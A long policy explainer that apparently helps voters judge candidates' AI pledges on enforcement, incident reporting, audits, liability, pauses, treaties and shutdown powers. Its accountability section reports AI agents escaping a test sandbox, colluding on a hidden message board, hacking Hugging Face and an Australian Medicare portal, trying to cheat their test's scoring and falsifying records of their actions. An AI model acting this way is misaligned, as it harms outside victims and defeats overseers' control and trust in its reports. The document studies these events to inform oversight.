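Anthropic's position on preemption shows how much the details matter. In June the company wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, Quartz (2026) reported. It wanted preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The bill that leaked in October would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

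An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump's December 2025 order tried to pressure states by directing the Commerce Department to withhold some money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

A candidate who supports a national standard can reduce the risk of a gap in enforcement by keeping state laws in force until the federal agency is ready to enforce the federal rules. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce those rules, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. A candidate who opposes preemption should explain how they would keep state rules from conflicting, since two states could eventually require incompatible tests for the same model.

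### What an enforcer needs

The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, ten times its maximum funding in 2024. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide much less.

The 50 full-time testers in the earlier example would cost $20 million a year. Enforcement might need another 40 people, including investigators, lawyers and security staff, for $16 million at the same rate. Another $24 million for computing and secure facilities would bring the total to $60 million, so the $40 million fee in the Senate pledge would be too small. If eight developers split $60 million equally, each would pay $7.5 million. That is 1.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.015 percent for one that takes in $50 billion, so the fee should rise with revenue.

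Funding alone won't fill the jobs, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, far below what frontier developers pay experienced researchers. A plan needs to give the agency special authority to pay more and hire quickly. It also needs to ban staff from owning shares in the companies they regulate. It could make senior staff wait a year before joining one of those companies, although a longer wait might deter the people the agency needs.

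Independence is harder to write into law. Congress can give an agency's head a fixed term, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop the president from firing such officials. Funding an agency through fees protects it from some budget cuts, but may make it reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois have some independence because they answer to voters instead of the governor, but they need campaign donations. Illinois pays its fines into an attorney general's fund, which could encourage the office to bring cases for the money.

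Some safeguards work even if the president can dismiss the agency's head. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it drops an investigation or lifts a restriction, and to give its inspector general, an internal watchdog, access to the full file. A candidate who promises a strong regulator should accept these limits even on a president from their own party.

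## Accountability: reports, audits, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Officials can't punish a breach or withdraw a model if they don't know anything went wrong. In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI publicly disclosed one break-in eight days after it ended, but took almost three months to tell the victim of the other. An accountability plan should specify how people find out about such incidents, who investigates them and who pays for the damage.

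### The agent break-ins of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Agents could fetch software from a server inside the company. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on that server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed around that time.

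On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the server crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had reached the internet again. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

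On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure prompted an investigation, which linked OpenAI's models to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. About 7 percent of the transcripts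 contained false records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were all small, but such records could mislead anyone trying to reconstruct an incident from logs.

The other break-in hit a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke in on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

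OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. But California counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if a model's deception of its developer raises the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said it was a mistake that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack, Pho reported. In August OpenAI, which had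 once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The table shows when reports would have been due if a broader rule had required them whenever agents escaped a test environment, scanned a network or took over a computer without permission.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date in 2026 | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
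|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using the message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents scanning the research network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of the software server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Its models' link to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| The Medicare breach | By 12 August | 15 August | 27 August |

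The 72-hour rule would have produced three reports before agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the 15-day rule only one. Neither rule would have sped up disclosure of the attack itself, because OpenAI announced it within a day of finding the link.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. California's emergency office can't order a company to stop a test, and it might not have understood what a message board for agents meant. The duty to report could still have helped inside OpenAI, because somebody senior would have had to decide whether to notify the state. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications in early July.

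In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would have shortened the 83-day delay by between 14 and 26 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, so only better monitoring could have prevented that part. A report to California might not have reached the Australian government, since SB 53 lets officials pass reports to state and federal bodies but does not mention foreign governments. A better rule would also require the company to tell the victim directly.

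A reporting deadline should come with a list of what the report must contain. By late July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth account of the attack, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

A broad reporting rule can flood officials with trivial reports, which is the usual objection to one. In 2018, a few months after Europe introduced a 72-hour rule for breaches of personal data, Britain's data regulator was taking about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them about breaches too minor to report. But only a few companies develop frontier AI. If eight developers each reported 80 incidents a year, officials would receive about 12 reports a week.

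Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation staff. NASA removes the names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents go through a separate, compulsory channel. An AI law could copy this split by requiring prompt reports of actual break-ins and collecting reports of near misses monthly.

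Reports can also expose secrets, including unfixed software flaws. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and, starting in 2027, will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. That protects companies, but a state office with a file of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. The first report could cover only what happened and who is affected, with technical details to follow after a fix.

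### Audits and investigations

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by an auditor that the developer chooses and pays. A candidate who wants stronger audits could propose sending the attorney general the full report instead of a redacted copy and letting the auditor publish its conclusions without the developer's edits.

A yearly audit would probably have missed the warning signs at OpenAI. The attack on 11 July came 46 days after 26 May, so an audit on a random date had about a one in eight chance of falling between them. But a good auditor could have found the underlying weakness much earlier. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests like ExploitGym. The company says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor might have prompted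 that change in time by asking which agents nobody was monitoring, rather than only checking OpenAI's paperwork against the law.

After an incident, the scope of the investigation matters as much as who conducts it. According to Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood review to the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The reviewers therefore could not assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know about. Within those limits they had good access, including more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers stated that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions.

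The Decoder reported that in late July, before that review, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. American aviation has a stronger system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the airlines and their regulator, can demand evidence and publishes what it finds, but it can't fine anyone. A candidate could propose a similar board for AI and specify what triggers an investigation, such as an agent breaking into an outsider's computer.

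Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they may sell to the companies they audit.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it matters who pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those hired by the plants to falsely report that pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. A candidate could apply this to AI by proposing that the state, not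 the developer, choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on developers. There are few qualified AI auditors, though, so random assignment might sometimes send an inexperienced one to the most advanced company.

### Whistleblowers

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack, so an employee could in principle have reported them. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors at least every quarter.

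Late amendments to California's AI law reduced the number of people its whistleblower protection covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintained the software server might not qualify, and a contractor would not. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers former employees and many contractors.

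Even a safety researcher might have struggled to use SB 53 in May, because agents leaving notes for each other didn't look like a threat to more than 50 lives or $1 billion in property. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, which could cover agents' use of other people's login credentials, but staff would have had to recognise that this might be illegal. A quick way to reach the company's security leaders would probably have helped more at that stage than a letter to the state. An outside channel matters more if executives already know about a danger and ignore it, as the New York Times reported of OpenAI.

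Money seems to encourage people to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where they can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but 14 percent in other industries. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. At those rates, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would earn a whistleblower at most $300,000, little compensation for an engineer who could lose a career and shares worth millions.

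Companies worry that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets or raise false alarms. A law can limit both risks by protecting confidential reports to named officials but not posts on social media. It should also cancel contract terms that punish people for speaking to those officials. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company, and it dropped these terms only after journalists reported them.

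### Lawsuits and insurance

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

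The suit has already added to what the public knows. It states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated constructively and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

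The two sides also disagree about who discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered the attack through its own alert on 19 July. A trial could settle the question by making engineers testify and hand over their messages.

Public nuisance law fits this case because the state can ask a judge to end a danger without first proving a large financial loss. But these lawsuits can be very slow. California counties and cities sued paint makers over lead in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses, such as polluted rivers and blocked roads.

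Attorneys general of both parties can use existing law against AI companies. Florida's Republican attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI over alleged deception and harm to children. A candidate for attorney general can therefore promise to investigate AI companies without waiting for a new law.

Victims can sue too, usually for negligence. They have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10 percent to 2 percent. It prevents $4 million of expected damage a year, so a company that skips it is negligent under this test.

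Once the company has bought the monitoring, it owes nothing for the remaining 2 percent, and the victims bear an expected loss of $1 million a year. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, the company pays even if it was careful. Victims also don't have to prove what went wrong inside the company's laboratory. Critics argue that a developer shouldn't pay for every crime a customer commits with its model, so a plan could limit strict liability to harm from a developer's own agents during training and testing.

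SB 53 leaves most of this to older law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost liability provisions before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

Liability would have done little about the Medicare breach, which caused almost no measurable damage. Like fines, it also works badly when the damage is very large, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance helps up to a point, since insurers can inspect developers and charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators carry $500 million of cover per site and share a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, so even that pool would have covered less than a tenth of it.

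Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been an enormous one. Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $10 million of expected harm per test. Since only 1 test in 100 leads to a break-in, courts would have to add $1 billion in damages to each break-in case to make the company pay for that expected harm.

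That is 1,000 times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional. A legislature might do better with a civil penalty paid to the state, but someone would still have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 chance.

Heavy liability can also favour large firms, which can absorb losses more easily. In the mid-1980s lawsuits over side effects drove all but one American manufacturer out of the market for whooping cough vaccine. Congress then set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without a trial. Supporters of heavy liability reply that a small developer with a dangerous model is the least able to pay its victims. Requiring insurance in proportion to a model's measured risk would spare most start-ups, though insurers have little data for setting prices.

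### Holding the government to account

Governments that test AI models can also make or hide mistakes. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details of the framework in November, five months after it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Outsiders can't tell whether every company faces the same tests or whether officials act on the results.

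Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help both attackers and companies that wanted to train their models to pass it. But the number of reviews and the rules for deciding them give away much less. A candidate for Congress could promise this:

> I will vote to require the Commerce Department to publish its testing agreements with AI companies and to report on its tests every six months. Each report will state how many models the department reviewed, how long the reviews took and what standard it applied. It will list every request to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The public version will omit test questions and trade secrets, and the intelligence committees will receive the full text.

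A president could veto such a bill, though Congress can attach it to the yearly defence act, which is harder to veto. In the meantime, committees can subpoena officials, and their leaders can ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the testing. Journalists can file freedom of information requests, but agencies may withhold classified material and trade secrets, and a lawsuit over a refusal can take years.

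Australia's parliament got an answer faster when Fatima Payman, a senator from outside the governing party, asked for the government's records on the Medicare breach. A minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November, two months after the breach became public. They showed the unread email, the nine days before the prime minister's office heard, and OpenAI's delays.

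## Slowing development, emergency powers and international agreements

Incident reports and audits help only if someone has time to act on them. Some candidates want to gain that time by slowing or pausing frontier AI development, or by banning its most advanced forms. A proposal to "slow down AI" is vague until the candidate explains which activity would slow down, what would trigger the slowdown, who would order it, how it would end and how anyone could verify that it was happening.

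### What a law could slow

A policy could slow the training of new models, their use inside the company, their release to customers, or their use in research on the next generation. Delaying a release gives hospitals and banks time to fix their software before criminals can use a new hacking tool. A delay would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a pre-release test. Slowing training postpones new abilities but does not affect existing models. Limits on automated research target recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one.

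A pause could start on a fixed date, after an incident, or when a model reaches a certain test score. A date is hard to dodge but doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. A test score tracks the danger more closely, but METR's three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much people could dispute it.

A candidate should plan the end of a pause as carefully as its start. Companies can wait out a pause that ends after six months whatever happens, and a pause that ends only when someone proves AI safe may never end. A candidate could instead promise a six-month pause that an agency may renew only if it publishes its reasons.

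### What people inside the industry have proposed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

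The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball, one of the signers, said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (thezvi quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A candidate who endorses the letter has therefore committed to little beyond research and diplomacy. Adding a budget and a date for the first working tools would make the pledge testable.

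Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that called for slower gains in AI abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He outlined a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

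The law would impose a waiting period on each frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable, though the company could still sell it. An agency could extend the period. Amodei had proposed in June that the government have the power to block unsafe models, and the law would extend that power to training runs and internal use.

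Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, described the big companies as jumping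 on a "hype train" about self-improvement.

### How much time a waiting period gains

A waiting period usually delays research by less than its own length, because the company's older models keep working. Suppose the older model doubles the speed of research and the new one would quadruple it. In a 75-day wait, the company does 150 days' worth of unaided research instead of 300. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the difference in 37.5 days, so the wait costs it half its length:

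> delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model is only 10 percent faster than the old one, a 75-day wait delays progress by about a week, but the delays add up over successive models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, has modelled the proposals in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively if it kept the rule throughout. Postponing the training run would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

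Those are the middle values of very wide ranges. They are also based on a wait that applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. A candidate who copies the idea should define "significantly", perhaps by comparing each model with the best one the company was using 90 days earlier.

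California legislators are already considering a version of this. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. From April 2027, they would have to observe a waiting period and keep their frontier research below a set share of their computing power. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

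The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait, which would largely determine its effect. Its supporters also found a serious loophole in both limits, which exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Efficient training may soon make such models good enough to do the research. Independent checks of the companies' figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect.

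### Bans and treaties

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

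Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and the institute has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

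The drafters accept that this could last for decades, sacrifice useful technology and America's lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies those drawbacks. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower, or who expects dangers to appear gradually enough for society to adapt, will find these drawbacks much too great.

A promise of "a treaty on superintelligence" doesn't specify the treaty's most important number, the limit on how much computation can be used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that the four with an absolute limit on training set it between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The highest limit would allow most models that companies sell today, while the lowest would stop companies from training their successors.

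| Proposal | What slows | Who decides | How it ends | How someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Governments | Not specified | Tools that nobody has built yet |
| Amodei's law | Use of each much stronger model in AI research | A government agency | After 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it | Outside evaluators working inside the company |
| SB 27 | The same, plus the share of computing power spent on research | California's legislature, then its emergency office | After a period still to be set | Company reports, with independent checks from late 2028 |
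| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | A council led by the US and China | When development can proceed safely, possibly after decades | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and spying |

### What inspectors could check

Counting chips is the most promising way to verify a treaty because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7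 million to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews soon, but a determined country could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them.

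A treaty could also make developers report large training runs. A simple log of each run would be easy to fake, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A stronger report would include the data, settings and saved copies of the model, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and compare the results. If a run is divided into 100 segments and inspectors repeat 20 chosen at random, they have a 20 percent chance of catching a violation in a single segment and about a 90 percent chance of catching one that affects ten.

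None of this helps with an undeclared data centre. Satellites can usually spot a site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, because it needs distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 looks much like a hotel or hospital. The table shows how quickly hidden sites could exceed two possible treaty limits, assuming each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Can satellites find them? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
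|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | No, they fit in a shipping container | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | No | 5 years | 500 years |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. This is also why the draft treaty bans more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. But training keeps getting more efficient, so a loose limit that inspectors can enforce today may permit dangerous models in a few years.

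Research into better training methods is even harder to detect. About half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports knowing of no method that could find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger, more visible clusters to confirm the best ones. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this work, so inspectors could also interview them. Interviews would become much less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because anyone can copy those systems.

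### Would China gain?

If America slows down and China does not, China has time to catch up. China has far fewer chips. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the world's 20 million to China, though some chips with no known owner may also be there. The gap between models is much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models.

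China may keep up with so few chips partly because its developers learn from American discoveries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and takes 12 months to catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a 90-day wait would threaten America's lead less than a pause of several years. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which supports keeping export controls during any slowdown.

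The model also supports a good argument against a slowdown. In it, some domestic limits made a catastrophe in the leading country less likely but raised the risk for the world, because the follower caught up just as AI was becoming most dangerous. A candidate who wants America to slow down alone should explain why that would not happen.

Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking safety agreements with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a US-China hotline for AI incidents. Lifland would pause American research at once, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's plan is coherent, but a candidate who adopts it has to say how long the talks may last, since America could lose its lead during them.

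In a mutual pause neither side gives up its position, but the deal becomes less stable if both countries keep building data centres. With more computing power, a country that secretly restarted its research would reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. Both countries in the example have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

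Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. Such a pause would probably need very cheap monitoring, joint safety research or a limit on new chips. It would also need an agreed response to cheating, which most work on verification leaves open. A candidate who favours a treaty should say whether a breach would lead to sanctions, a resumption of American research, or an attack on a hidden data centre.

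### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a looser agreement that more countries could accept. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
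2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reports and independent checks could become testable pledges once the countries agree on deadlines and who does the checking. Under a shared reporting rule, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier. No government can yet guarantee that AI will stay under control. Britain's own AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

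The four guardrails don't include a limit on training or a pause. The institute will publish proposed standards for discussion, but G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws. A British candidate who supports the compact should therefore say which of its standards they would put into British law if other countries refused to sign.

### Emergency shutdowns

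Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart. An emergency power would let a public official order a stop if a company refused or did not recognise the danger.

American law gives no official a clear power of this kind. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but it is unclear whether a data centre would count as such a facility. From July 2027, SB 27 would let California's emergency office limit the rate of AI progress in further ways, a broader role than its present one of receiving reports. The bill's supporters complain that the office would have no power to audit companies in the meantime,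 so it might have to rely on what they chose to tell it.

An official should need much less evidence to order a very short stop than a long one. Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, and that the feared accident would cost $10 billion. A one-day stop is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the accident. A 30-day stop costs $1.5 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 15 percent.

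An order to stop is useless if nobody knows where the model is running. Developers would have to keep a current list of sites, including rented ones, and be able to halt their agents and cancel their passwords without deleting the logs. Data centres would need separate power and network controls for each customer's chips, so that stopping one model did not shut down a hospital's records in the next room. Hospitals and other essential services that use the model would need a backup. A candidate could put this into a pledge:

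> I will introduce a bill letting the Commerce Secretary stop a frontier model for up to 72 hours if its agents break into an outsider's computers or its developer cannot account for every running copy. A longer stop will need a federal judge's approval. Developers and data centres must rehearse a shutdown twice a year. The department will publish its reasons for each order within 30 days.

The 72-hour limit would make it harder to repeat the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026. An official could still misuse the power within those three days, for example by stopping a company's model on the day of a rival's launch. The power also wouldn't stop people from running downloaded weights, or stop agents that had copied themselves to computers abroad.

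Britain's preparations are more limited. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would learn of attacks sooner, but it has not announced a shutdown power to go with the bill.

### Do limits on data centres make AI safer?

The most popular AI promise of 2026 was to limit data centre construction, and some communities have put such limits to a vote. Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so a limit could in principle slow its development. How much depends mainly on whether the developer can build somewhere else.

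Gan assumes that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of computing power. If a county blocked a site that would have supplied 5 percent of a developer's computing power, and the developer built no replacement, the developer's research would slow by about 2.5 percent. In practice, the developer would probably build in another county and lose some months. It could also protect its research progress by reserving its existing chips for research and serving fewer customers, in which case the public would bear the loss.

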